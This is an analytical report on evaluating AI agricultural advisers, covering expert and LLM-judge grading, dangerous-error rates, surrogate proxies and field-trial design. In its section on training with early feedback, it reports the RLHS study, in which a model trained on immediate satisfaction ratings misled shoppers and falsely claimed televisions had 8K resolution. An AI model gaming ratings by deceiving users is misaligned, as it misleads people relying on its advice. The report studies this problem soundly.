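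Fine-tuning GPT-4o Mini on expert answers raised its recall from 26% to 50%, while precision fell from 64% to 53%. The fall is hard to interpret because a true fact missing from the expert's answer lowers precision as much as an invented one. Precision also needs to be read alongside recall, since the small model Llama 3 8B reached 94% precision by offering very few facts, and its recall was only 13%. Singh and colleagues accept lower precision in exchange for higher recall because they consider leaving out a safety precaution riskier than adding something slightly inexact. That is reasonable for precautions, but an invented dose can do more harm than a missing one.

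Errors therefore need weighting by harm. The reference answers contain about nine facts each, and an answer of that length whose only error was a tenfold overdose of insecticide would still have a precision of 89%. Digital Green runs a separate check for contradictions to catch such errors. Its example is an answer that recommends 5 ml of imidacloprid per litre of water where the expert wrote 0.5 ml. Its reviewers also exclude any answer that recommends a banned pesticide or omits a required safety instruction. An operator can apply the same rule before launch, so that one such answer blocks release whatever the average score. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) lists other high-risk subjects, including disease diagnosis, food safety, extreme weather and spending on inputs.

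Dangerous errors are rare, so it takes many questions to find them. If an adviser answers n randomly chosen queries without a dangerous error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 114 queries that is 2.6%, or about 1,000 dangerous answers a day for a service that handles 40,000 queries a day. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers without a dangerous error. Evaluators can find dangerous errors with fewer questions by drawing extra ones from the high-risk subjects, where most of these errors are likely to be.

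### Grading the answers

Graders should see the answers in random order, without knowing which system wrote them. Two graders should score some of the answers, because a score means little if another competent agronomist would have given a different one. At Digital Green, two reviewers independently scored 20% of the answers. Another 10% of the queue was answers the team had already scored, which showed whether its standards were drifting. Reviewers agreed on more than 90% of doses and application rates, but less often on matters such as organic versus chemical pest control. Both methods may work, so grading against an answer key that accepts only one can penalize good advice.

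Digital Green also ran a blind comparison. Four agronomists preferred the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model's in 203 of 308 pairs, though they had to choose one even when the two seemed equal. No two agronomists judged the same pair, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed. The fine-tuned model gave about 40% more facts per answer, and the agronomists may have preferred its answers for being more thorough without checking every detail.

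### What the published tests found

Collis and colleagues describe services in Kenya and Bihar that had received 28,896 questions from users. Agronomists combined common user questions with their own to make a set of 114, and wrote the reference answers. They rated several language models on correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, actionability and clarity. All the models scored highly, with no statistically significant differences between them.

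The models may have been equally good, or the questions may have been too easy to separate them. Collis and colleagues found it hard to write a demanding question with one right answer, because the answer depends heavily on the previous crop, the fertiliser already applied and what the farmer can afford. A question that can be answered without those details mostly tests general knowledge, which language models have plenty of.

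AI Agribench has the same problem. Its organisers used a language model to draft questions and answers from US extension publications, and 23 experts reviewed 951 of them. For the final test, the organisers kept the 416 that every reviewer rated good and dropped 85 that one reviewer rated good and another rated not good. Dropping these makes the answer key more reliable but probably removes some of the harder questions. Giving a leading model a library of farm documents did not significantly improve its already high score. According to the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* (2026), the test leaves out decisions that depend on a particular field, but later versions will cover more of what is needed to answer real farmers' questions.

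AI advice can look worse when it is tested on local questions. Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026) describes an informal test of eight AI platforms on ten questions about growing cucumbers. An extension educator rated the answers against what they would have recommended themselves. Gemini's free version and Grok 3 did relatively well, while some other platforms gave incomplete or potentially harmful answers for local conditions. The test shows that bad answers occur, but ten questions and one rater are too few to rank the platforms reliably.

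### Whether an LLM judge can stand in for the agronomist

Agronomists can't read 40,000 answers a day, so operators use LLM judges for routine grading, but they need to test each judge first. In *Pezego-HITL*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a judge for an AI pest-control adviser in Ghana. Extension officers reviewed 135 of the adviser's recommendations, accepted 116 and made substantive corrections to 19. The judge flagged 16 of the 19 corrected recommendations and wrongly flagged two of the accepted ones.

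Raw agreement exaggerates how good such a judge is. One that approved everything would have agreed with the officers 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77 and an accuracy of 91.9%, but their counts give a kappa of about 0.84 and 130 agreements out of 135, or 96.3%. Either kappa indicates good agreement, but the operator should care more that the judge missed three of the 19 faulty recommendations. With so few faulty recommendations, the judge's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 40%.

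The officers also saw the AI's draft before deciding, and people tend to accept a plausible draft. Any error an officer overlooked counts as a correct answer in this test. A stricter design would have officers write their own recommendation before seeing the AI's.

Li and colleagues then used the judge on 1,240 simulated queries. The judge rated 94% of the full system's answers as compliant with pesticide rules, compared with 62% for the language model alone. The largest gain came from looking products up in a structured database instead of searching documents. No judge is needed to check whether a product is registered for a crop, because ordinary software can look it up in the records. The 94% figure is less certain, because the judge agreed with officers on 135 workshop reports but may do worse on other queries.

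Judges can also score advice too highly. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote advice for a Japanese rice farm and revised it ten times. Twelve crop scientists and 14 LLM judges scored the 11 versions from 1 to 7 in random order, without knowing which was which.

| Version | Crop scientists' average | LLM judges' average |
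|---|---|---|
| First draft | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Best version | 4.9 (third revision) | 6.2 (fourth revision) |
| Tenth revision | 2.6 | 5.2 |

An operator who relied on the judges would have thought the last version better than the first, while the crop scientists thought it much worse. The judges did rank the versions in roughly the same order as the scientists, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.90 depending on the criterion. An operator could therefore use the judges to help choose between drafts, but not to tell whether a draft was good enough to send. Collis and colleagues found weaker agreement, with low to medium correlations between their judge's scores and agronomists' ratings.

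Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because they make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on general questions, not farm ones. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges built from small open models had a ρ of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their ρ was 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

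AI Agribench uses three judges from different companies and never lets a model grade itself. This stops models from favouring their own answers but does not make the judges' errors independent. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For an AI farm adviser, agronomists would have to grade that set themselves. They should also regularly grade a random sample of the answers the judges passed, because they will never find out what the judges miss if they see only the flagged answers.

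### Errors that experts and models share

Experts and automated judges can agree and still be wrong. In the Japanese study, both groups gave later versions of the advice higher marks for considering costs, although the farm's data didn't include costs. The scoring guide's criterion was whether the advice addressed costs, and the later versions did so without evidence.

An answer key can have the same effect. Durgude, in *Can AI Teach Farmers?*, compared crop calendars from four chatbots with standard practice for the Borlaug Institute for South Asia (BISA). The chatbots' fertiliser advice varied widely. Some recommended too much nitrogen and too little phosphorus and potassium, and they often failed to split the fertiliser into several doses. These may be real faults, but standard practice was the benchmark and scored a perfect 10 on every criterion, so a chatbot that improved on it would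 also have lost marks. The scoring is doubtful even against that benchmark. The article calls DeepSeek's sowing date of 15 March the closest to the recommended 30 March, although Gemini's date of 1 April was closer.

The maize example shows how a whole panel could go wrong. Suppose the review takes place when universities still teach the yield-goal rule (the figures here are invented). An expert expects 12 tonnes of grain per hectare, allows 20 kg of nitrogen per tonne and subtracts 50 kg because soybean grew there before, which gives 190 kg, the farmer's usual rate. Ten other experts who learned the same rule and three LLM judges trained on the same bulletins get the same answer. All mark the adviser's 150 kg as too low.

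Yet in the Midwest trials, most yield-goal tools recommended higher rates where the crop needed less. The panel's unanimous verdict was therefore poor evidence against 150 kg, though the trials don't prove that 150 kg was right for this field. More graders would have made the verdict look stronger without making it more reliable. An adviser fine-tuned on the experts' answers would have learned to recommend 190 kg and received full marks for it.

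This objection is much weaker for errors that cause quick and obvious harm. There have been many chances to correct textbook errors about herbicides, but far fewer to correct nitrogen rates that are too high. Review is therefore most reliable for errors that can destroy a crop or poison someone before any trial could produce results. In Ghana, 16 of the officers' 19 corrections concerned the choice or dose of pesticide, and the officers made them before the advice would have reached a farmer.

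### What review can settle

| Question about the advice | Can review settle it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the product legal on this crop, at this dose? | Yes, against the current label | Nothing, if the label is up to date |
| Did the adviser use the field's data correctly? | Yes | Nothing, if the data are right |
| Did it ask for a missing fact that matters? | Yes | Nothing |
| Has it identified the disease? | Sometimes | A field visit or laboratory test when symptoms fit several diseases |
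| Is the nitrogen rate the most profitable one? | Only if the rate is absurd | Response trials |
| Would sowing a week earlier pay? | Only if the date is plainly unsuitable | Trials over several seasons |
| Do farmers who receive the advice earn more? | No | A randomised comparison between farms |

An operator can act on the first three rows immediately by correcting the adviser or sending the query to a person. Penn State Extension designed its AI tool, Tilva, to route high-risk questions to its educators. For the last three rows, passing review means only that the advice is safe enough to try. A careful agronomist could defend either 150 or 190 kg of nitrogen on the maize field, and would be right to approve either.

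## Using early measurements in place of the final outcome

An agronomist who could approve either 150 or 190 kg of nitrogen can learn more before October. Within weeks of sowing, someone can ask the farmer what they did with the advice, test the soil for nitrate and measure leaf colour. Each is a proxy, an early measurement used in place of an outcome not yet observed. Expert ratings of the advice are also proxies, and are available even sooner. A proxy can cut the wait from months to weeks, but a poor one can make harmful advice look beneficial, and that risk grows when an operator trains or selects the adviser on it.

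### What each proxy misses

| Proxy | When it is available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use and satisfaction | The same day | Whether the farmer acted on the advice, and whether it helped |
| Reported adoption | Days to weeks | Errors in the farmer's account, and whether the advice was right |
| Soil nitrate | Four to six weeks after sowing | Nitrogen below the sampled layer, and later gains and losses |
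| Canopy greenness | When maize has eight to ten leaves | Slight shortages, and anything that happens after the reading |
| Satellite yield estimate | Mid-season to just before harvest | Late damage, grain quality and much of what happens on very small plots |

Satisfaction is the quickest early measurement to collect. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* describes a survey, conducted in partnership with Digital Green, of 450 Kenyan users of Digital Green's advice service, FarmerChat. 99% said the recommendations were trustworthy, which leaves almost no room for the score to rise if the advice gets better. Also, 87% knew of no good alternative, so they had little to compare the service with.

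The survey measured adoption more carefully. Interviewers reminded farmers of the subjects of their last three questions, but not of the answers, and asked what they had done. About 66% reported acting on an answer, and 80% of those described something that at least partly matched the advice, so roughly half gave an account consistent with having followed it. Because farmers' accounts may be inaccurate, it helps to compare surveys with satellite data, as researchers did in a trial in Odisha, India. Even a perfect record of adoption can't show whether the advice was right, because farmers can also follow bad advice.

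Soil nitrate is closer to what the crop needs. The late-spring test uses a sample from the top 30 cm of soil, so it misses nitrate that rain has washed deeper, and it can't show what the soil will release or lose later. Fertiliser spread at planting can also hide how much nitrogen the soil supplies by itself. Ransom and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania study in which that state's own nitrate test explained 48% of the variation in the economically optimum rate, compared with 20% for the best test in the Midwest trials. A proxy that works in one region may therefore need retesting in another.

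To measure greenness, a sensor compares how strongly the leaves reflect near-infrared light (NIR) and light at the edge of the visible red (RE). A common measure is (NIR − RE) / (NIR + RE). Software divides the crop's reading by that of well-fertilised plants, and a ratio below 1 suggests a nitrogen shortage. But a slight shortage is hard to see. A lack of sulphur also makes leaves pale, so an operator could wrongly blame the nitrogen rate. Bare soil between young plants dilutes the reading, and a dense canopy can saturate it.

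The recommendation also depends on how the reference reading for well-fertilised plants is obtained. Ransom and colleagues estimated it statistically, while an earlier analysis of the same trials took it from real plots that had received plenty of nitrogen. Recommendations from the earlier method were about 40 kg per hectare lower on average, a difference as large as the disagreement between the adviser and the farmer in the maize example.

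Satellites take similar readings over a whole season, and a model fitted to past harvests turns them into estimated yields. Satellites can cover every field, including those of farmers who don't answer surveys. But clouds interrupt the readings, and one pixel may take in several smallholders' plots. The models also tend to overestimate low yields and underestimate high ones, which makes the difference between good and bad advice look smaller than it is.

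### Combining proxies into a surrogate index

An operator with several proxies could emphasise whichever one favours the new version of the adviser. A surrogate index removes that choice by combining the proxies into a single prediction of the long-term outcome, weighting each by how well it has predicted that outcome in the past. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to use one to estimate a treatment's long-term effect early.

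Suppose an operator assigns wheat fields at random to the old or the new version of an adviser, and wants to know by early June how the new version affects yield. The method has four steps:

1. Collect past data that include both the proxies and the harvested yields. These records don't have to show what advice each field received.
2. Fit a model that predicts yield from the proxies and from facts settled before the advice, such as soil type.
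3. Measure the same proxies in both arms of the new trial, and use the model to predict the yield of every field.
4. Subtract the average prediction under the old advice from the average prediction under the new advice.

In symbols, let S stand for the proxies, X for the facts settled before the advice, and Y for the yield. The index is the expected yield of past fields with the same proxies and the same characteristics:

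index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, past data]

When the model is linear, the operator multiplies the advice's effect on each proxy by that proxy's coefficient and adds up the results.

Random assignment makes the comparison between the two arms fair, but the index requires two further assumptions. W denotes which advice a field received, and P denotes whether the field belongs to the past data or the new trial. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of".

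**Surrogacy** (Y ⊥ W | S, X) means that, among fields in the new trial with the same proxies and characteristics, knowing which advice a field received would not help predict its yield. The advice must therefore affect yield only in ways that the proxies capture.

**Comparability** (Y ⊥ P | S, X) means that a field in the new trial has the same expected yield, and the same spread of possible yields, as a past field with the same proxy measurements and characteristics.

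Some failures of comparability don't bias the estimated effect. If every field in the trial yielded half a tonne less than past fields of the same greenness, the error would be equal in both arms and would cancel out in step 4. A change in the slope, meaning the amount of grain that extra greenness adds, is more serious. If a drought cut the slope to a third of its usual value, the estimated effect would be three times too large.

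The method's main weakness is that nobody can test either assumption in June, because the trial fields have no yields yet and the past records don't include the advice.

If the assumptions hold, though, the index can give a more precise estimate of the advice's effect than harvested yields can. Late hail or a patch of disease lowers yields in some fields for reasons unrelated to the advice, which adds noise to a comparison of harvests but not to a comparison of predictions made in June. If surrogacy fails, this precision is misleading, because the estimate will be wrong despite its narrow margin of error.

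### When a greener crop yields less

Suppose (the figures are invented) that in past data, wheat that was one standard deviation greener yielded 0.6 tonnes per hectare more. The new version of the adviser recommends more nitrogen, which raises greenness by half a standard deviation, so the index predicts a gain of 0.3 tonnes per hectare. But the extra nitrogen also makes the plants tall and top-heavy. After the last greenness reading, heavy rain knocks many of them over (lodging), reducing yield by 0.4 tonnes per hectare.

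| | Old advice | New advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenness (standard deviations from the old average) | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Yield forecast by the index (t/ha) | 8.0 | 8.3 | +0.3 |
| Loss from lodging (t/ha) | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Harvested yield (t/ha) | 8.0 | 7.9 | −0.1 |

The new advice improved the proxy but reduced the yield, even though greener crops usually yield more. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out. Higher values of the proxy must be associated with better outcomes, the treatment must raise the proxy, and among cases with the same proxy value, the treated ones must do at least as well as the untreated ones. The wheat example meets the first two conditions but not the third, because at any given greenness, fields under the new advice yielded 0.4 tonnes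 less.

The best-known case of a misleading proxy comes from medicine. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, and randomly assigned them to continue treatment or take a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

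Proxies don't always fail this badly. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) also describes a treatment that received early approval and later proved to lengthen survival. It is difficult to tell the two cases apart before the outcome is observed.

Confounding can produce the paradox even when the treatment works entirely through the proxy. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, give the example of a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are less likely to cancel, which explains part of the link between viewing and staying subscribed. If a new feature greatly increases viewing among people who would have stayed anyway, but slightly reduces it among those close to cancelling, total viewing rises while the number of subscribers falls.

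In a wheat field, soil can play the same part as free time, because deep, fertile soil both makes the crop greener and helps it fill its grain. If half of the 0.6 tonnes came from better soil, making a crop greener with fertiliser would add only 0.3 tonnes per standard deviation. The new advice would then gain 0.15 tonnes instead of 0.3, even if no plants fell over.

A good average can also hide harm to some farmers. Suppose lodging hit a quarter of the fields and reduced yields there by one tonne per hectare. The average effect would still be a gain of 0.05 tonnes per hectare, so the new version would pass. But a quarter of the farmers would have lost 0.7 tonnes per hectare by following advice that the index scored as a gain for everyone.

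Using more proxies can help. An index that included plant height might have forecast some of the lodging, if the past data contained enough tall crops that fell over. Athey and colleagues make a similar point about advertising. Clicks predict sales when adverts are informative, but a misleading advert can attract clicks without creating any interest in the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the website makes overestimating sales less likely.

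### How well the index has worked

Researchers can test a surrogate index on old experiments by checking its estimates against the known final results. Athey and colleagues did this with a job-training programme for people on welfare in California. In Riverside County, the programme assigned 4,405 people to training and 1,040 to a control group, and it raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers built an index from the records of 13,725 people in three other parts of the state, applied it to the first six quarters of data from Riverside, and estimated an effect of 6.1 points.

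The index was much more accurate than assuming that the early effect would last. Training raised employment by 11.7 points over the first six quarters, nearly twice the nine-year average, because the benefit later faded. But the index needed enough early data. With one quarter instead of six, it estimated an effect of only 1.1 points.

It was also more precise. The paper reports standard errors 35% smaller than those of the nine-year results, an improvement that would otherwise take more than twice as many participants. Its detailed results show a larger reduction, from 1.2 points to 0.6.

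This success depended heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the same six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. When the researchers checked both assumptions against the later results, surrogacy appeared to hold at six quarters but comparability did not. The forecast may still have been accurate because the mismatch was similar for trained and untrained people. The researchers also knew that six quarters were enough only because they had all nine years of data. They recommend building a public library of indices that have passed such tests, so later studies can reuse them.

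A test on nine long-running randomised trials in development economics gave a less favourable result. On average, the surrogate index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations, probably because some proxies were missing and the prediction models were imperfect. Its standard errors were about half those of the long-term results. Bias was no smaller when the model predicted outcomes more accurately in the past data. Similarly, Wang and Yang found that accurate yield models did not give more profitable advice.

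It would be unsafe for an operator to treat the index as a cautious estimate in farm advice, since the forecast in the wheat example was 0.4 tonnes too high. Nitrogen has several harmful effects that early measurements can miss, while development programmes that give people money or training may have few.

The largest tests come from technology companies. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked whether a surrogate index based on 14 days of data from Netflix experiments led to the same conclusions as results measured on day 63. It did about 95% of the time, but it identified only 65% of the changes that the later results would have supported launching. *PROXIMA* (2026) interprets another of the study's figures as meaning that 79% of the launches based on the index would have been justified by the day-63 results.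 The later results would then not support about one launch in five, though those launches would not necessarily be harmful.

These results may not carry over to farming, because Netflix's proxies were early readings of the outcome itself, and a maize crop yields no grain in its first 14 days. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which reports what companies have learned from such experiments, warns that early readings can work poorly when the outcome has no natural short-run version, when it is a rare one-time event, or when a product changes radically. The first two conditions apply to a harvest, and the third may apply to a new AI adviser.

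### Learning from past experiments

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that avoids the surrogacy assumption by learning from past experiments instead of individual records. The study used 196 completed experiments from the delivery company DoorDash, taking from each the daily effects from days 6 to 19 and the effect on day 55. To forecast a new experiment's long-term effect, the method finds past experiments whose early effects followed a similar path and fits a line from the early effects to the day-55 effect.

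The distinction matters because the effect of a change can develop differently from the outcome itself, as it did in DoorDash's data. For example, a crop that is greener because of extra fertiliser may gain less yield than one that is greener because of good soil. This difference would show up in past trials of extra fertiliser but not in ordinary farm records.

Hartog and colleagues tested the method in date order, using the earlier experiments to predict the next 50. It was more accurate than two simpler methods that used the same summary data. They couldn't compare it directly with the standard surrogate index, which needs records for each user.

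An operator of a farm adviser won't have 196 experiments of its own, but archived response trials could serve if someone measured greenness in them. Suppose that 30 such trials (invented, like the figures that follow) give this line for the effects of extra nitrogen:

effect on yield = 0.5 × effect on greenness − 0.15

The forecast gain for the new wheat advice, which raised greenness by 0.5 standard deviations, would now be 0.10 tonnes per hectare instead of 0.3. The forecast would be above zero only if extra nitrogen raised greenness by more than 0.3 standard deviations. The −0.15 is the average change in yield from side effects such as lodging in the past trials. The forecast would still be too high in an unusually wet June, when more of the crop falls over.

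*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) presents a method for dealing with hidden confounding, where a hidden cause, such as a worker's ability, affects both the early measurements and the final outcome. The method requires two kinds of indirect evidence about this cause. For job training, one could be a test score from before the programme and the other a survey of motivation afterwards. In farming, yields from earlier years might serve as the first kind, because they reflect soil quality. On data from Job Corps, a US training programme for young people, the method came close to the experimental results, while the standard index was biased.

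Hung and Chen still assume that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early measurements. Their method could therefore correct the forecast for fertile soil, but not for lodging.

### Training an adviser on early feedback

The problem changes when the operator uses the proxy to train the adviser as well as to evaluate it. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters judge an answer before anyone knows its consequences, the model learns to produce answers that seem helpful at the time.

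*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly an early measurement can mislead. The researchers trained small language models to advise shoppers who needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the models could see every product's features. One model was trained on ratings that simulated shoppers gave straight after the conversation. During training, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to shoppers fell below zero. In one case, the model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

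Their alternative, called hindsight simulation, shows the rater a likely outcome before asking for a rating. A second model simulates what the shopper buys and whether it meets the need. The researchers then compared the two training methods with 200 human participants:

| How the model was trained | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True benefit (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
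|---|---|---|---|---|
| On immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| On ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

An operator who looked only at the immediate ratings would have thought the two models equally good. But those ratings no longer correlated significantly with the true benefit for the model trained on them, though they still did for the other model. Training on a proxy can therefore make it unreliable, even if the operator checked it carefully beforehand and found that it worked.

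The study covers shopping, restaurant recommendations and online course advising, and its human participants tested only the shopping advice. But farm advisers face a similar risk when farmers rate answers on the day they receive them. A farmer who has already bought cheap seed may prefer to hear that it will do well, and a model trained on that farmer's ratings could repeat the reassurance to others for months before the first harvest.

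Hindsight simulation would be harder in farming. In the shopping study, the simulator could look up whether a television had 8K resolution, but a farm version would have to predict a harvest. The crop model Maize-N lost more profit than any other tool in the Midwest trials, so it would be a poor choice for evaluating nitrogen advice. Liang and colleagues argue that the adviser can't use the conversation to make the simulator's forecast more optimistic, because the simulator doesn't receive it. This is an advantage over a human rater, but the adviser could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overestimates.

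Choosing among finished versions has a similar effect to training. Suppose an operator tests 100 equally good versions of an adviser and measures each one's effect on greenness with a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations. By luck alone, the top scorer would appear to raise greenness by about 0.25 standard deviations. The index would convert this into a forecast gain of 0.15 tonnes per hectare, although the true gain is zero.

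Measuring the winner again on new fields removes this kind of luck, but it doesn't help if the winner really does make crops greener by recommending too much nitrogen. The more versions an operator tries, the more likely it is that one of them uses such a shortcut, and choosing the version with the greenest crops will favour it.

### A test for accepting a proxy

A proxy that predicts yield well across fields hasn't yet shown that it can judge advice. It has to forecast the effects of changes in advice, and the best evidence for that is a set of past trials with both early measurements and harvests. An operator could test a proxy, or an index built from several, like this:

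1. Write down what the proxy will decide, for which crops, regions and kinds of advice. A proxy that is good at comparing sowing dates may be useless for nitrogen.
2. Ask agronomists how the new advice could change yield or profit without changing the proxy. For extra nitrogen the list would include lodging, disease, grain protein and the cost of the fertiliser. Measure each of these separately, or don't use the proxy for that decision.
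3. Build the index on some seasons and forecast the effects in trials from other seasons. Compare each forecast with the effect at harvest.
4. Calculate what would have happened if the operator had followed the forecasts. Netflix did this before adopting a new proxy, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), by comparing the total gains that different launch rules would have produced across 123 past tests.
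5. Repeat the comparison for separate groups, such as wet and dry sites or large and small farms. *PROXIMA* offers a way of scoring a proxy's reliability and finding the groups where it fails.
6. Set the smallest forecast gain that justifies acting.

Past errors can supply the figure for step 6. If the errors in forecasting the effect on harvested yield averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.15 tonnes per hectare, a forecast gain of 0.3 tonnes would leave about a 2% chance that the advice reduced yields. A forecast gain of 0.1 tonnes would leave a 25% chance, and the operator should wait for the harvest.

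The wheat advice, with its forecast gain of 0.3 tonnes, could have passed step 6 if the past trials were all in dry years without lodging. In that case, only step 2 would have caught the problem. The number of past trials also limits confidence in the proxy. If it pointed in the right direction in all 30 trials, it could still be wrong up to about 10% of the time, by the same 3/n rule that applies to dangerous answers.

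### When to stop using it

A proxy can pass this test and stop working later, so the operator has to keep collecting harvest results from some of the fields where the proxy guided a decision. Choosing those fields at random prevents the most cooperative farmers from dominating the check. These rules would then decide when to retire the proxy:

- **The forecasts drift.** Stop using the proxy if a season's average forecast error is more than two standard errors from zero and large enough to have changed a decision.
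- **The proxy and the harvest part ways.** Stop if successive versions of the adviser keep improving the proxy while harvested yield or profit stays level or falls.
- **The adviser has trained on it.** Treat the proxy as untested from then on, and repeat the acceptance test with harvests grown on the new advice. Keep at least one early measurement out of training and selection, so that it can still serve as a check.
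- **The conditions change.** Repeat the test before using the proxy with a new crop, region, sensor or kind of advice.

After retiring a proxy, the operator should also review the decisions that relied on it, starting with those where the forecast gain was smallest.

An index fitted to one season's yield will also miss slower harm, such as phosphorus reserves running down over several years. A soil test every few years can serve as the proxy in that case, and it costs little compared with waiting for yields to fall.

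## Designing a field trial that can detect the difference

An operator can trust a proxy only after checking it against harvests from trials that compare the advice with what the farmer would otherwise have done. On a working farm, this usually means a strip trial, in which the farmer applies each treatment to long strips as wide as the machinery. Satellite guidance keeps the strips straight and the combine records the yield, so the trial fits into normal field work.

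In the maize example, some strips would get the adviser's 150 kg of nitrogen per hectare and others the farmer's usual 190 kg. The trial tests the adviser, not one particular rate, so on another farm the two rates might be 210 and 180 kg. The farmer should write down the planned rate before seeing the advice. Otherwise the farmer may shift towards the adviser's rate, and the trial would no longer compare the advice with what the farmer would have done without it.

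The adviser and the farmer will agree on many fields, and strips there would show no difference. If they agree on 60% of fields and the advice raises yield by 3% on the rest, the average gain over all fields is 1.2%. A trial across all fields would need about six times as many sites to detect that gain as a trial on the disputed fields alone. Putting strips only on the disputed fields therefore costs less, and multiplying the measured gain by the share of such fields gives the average over all fields.

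In *Conducting On-Farm Trials*, Licht tells Iowa farmers to use the farm's standard practice as the control and to keep everything except the treatment the same across strips. Border rows keep nitrogen or spray from one strip out of the next strip's harvest. Licht advises against simply splitting a field in half, and recommends at least four replicates.

### Blocks, replicates and a random order

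The reason for avoiding split fields is that yield can vary widely within a field, even under the same treatment. In 1910, at the Rothamsted research station in England, Mercer and Hall chose an acre of wheat that looked uniform, treated it all the same and harvested it as 500 separate plots (*The Experimental Error of Field Trials*, 1911). Yields ranged from about 30% below the average to about 30% above it. Two treatments with no effect could have appeared to differ greatly if each had been tested on one of those plots.

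Splitting a plot into scattered pieces helped more than making it larger. In a field of mangolds, a root crop for livestock, Mercer and Hall found a standard deviation of 4.5% for plots of about 80 square metres that were each a single piece of land. It fell to about 2.7% when they made up the same area from four small pieces in different parts of the field.

Ronald Fisher, a statistician who joined Rothamsted in 1919, turned such findings into rules for laying out trials. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, aimed both to make trials more precise and to provide a valid estimate of their remaining error, two goals that experimenters had tended to confuse. Fisher (1932), in *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation*, explains that experimenters can't simply correct for the soil because, although neighbouring plots tend to be alike,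 the pattern is too irregular for a simple formula.

Fisher's solution combines blocking, replication and randomization. Blocking divides the land into small areas that each contain every treatment, so the experimenter compares neighboring strips. Replication repeats the comparison in several blocks, which reduces the error and shows how large it is. Randomization assigns treatments to strips at random within each block.

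Here are invented results from four blocks of the maize field, in tonnes per hectare:

| Block | 190 kg of nitrogen | 150 kg of nitrogen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 12.7 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 11.0 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.4 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 12.3 | +0.1 |
| Average | 12.4 | 12.1 | −0.3 |

The four differences have a standard deviation of about 1.0 tonne. Dividing by the square root of four gives a standard error of 0.5 tonnes for the average difference. Ignoring the blocks and comparing two groups of four strips would nearly double the standard error, because block 2 yields poorly at either rate. Even with blocking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.9 tonnes to a gain of 1.3.

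Blocking can't remove differences inside a block, where one strip may still be wetter than its neighbour, so the order of the strips has to be random. Suppose the farmer always puts the 150 kg strip on the left, and the field gets steadily wetter towards the right. The same rate then has the better soil in every block, by a similar amount. The four differences are close together, so the trial looks precise even though they are all off in the same direction. If the farmer tosses a coin to set the order in each block, uneven soil makes the differences vary, and how much they vary shows how far the average could be off.

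Four blocks don't provide much protection against a chance result. If the two rates were equally effective, one would still do better in all four blocks one time in eight. With six blocks, this would happen one time in 32. A standard t-test on four blocks can give a significant result at the 5% level only because it also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.

### Why the strip counts once

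A combine records yield every metre or so, so one strip can produce hundreds of readings. But the farmer tossed only one coin per strip, so all its readings share the result of that toss. If the strip lies on good soil, they will all be high. Treating each reading, or each pixel on the yield map, as independent evidence is called pseudo-replication, and it makes four comparisons look like hundreds.

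Cao, Rakshit and colleagues at Curtin University in Western Australia reported a simulation in *Statistical Elements of a Successful Farm-scale Trial* (October 2026), in which they fitted more than 3 million statistical models. They generated a large field whose yield averaged 2.5 tonnes per hectare and varied smoothly from place to place, then positioned trials at random on it. Each trial compared nitrogen rates of 0, 60 and 120 kg per hectare in strips about 30 metres wide. The researchers varied the strip length, number of replicates, treatment order and method of analysis.

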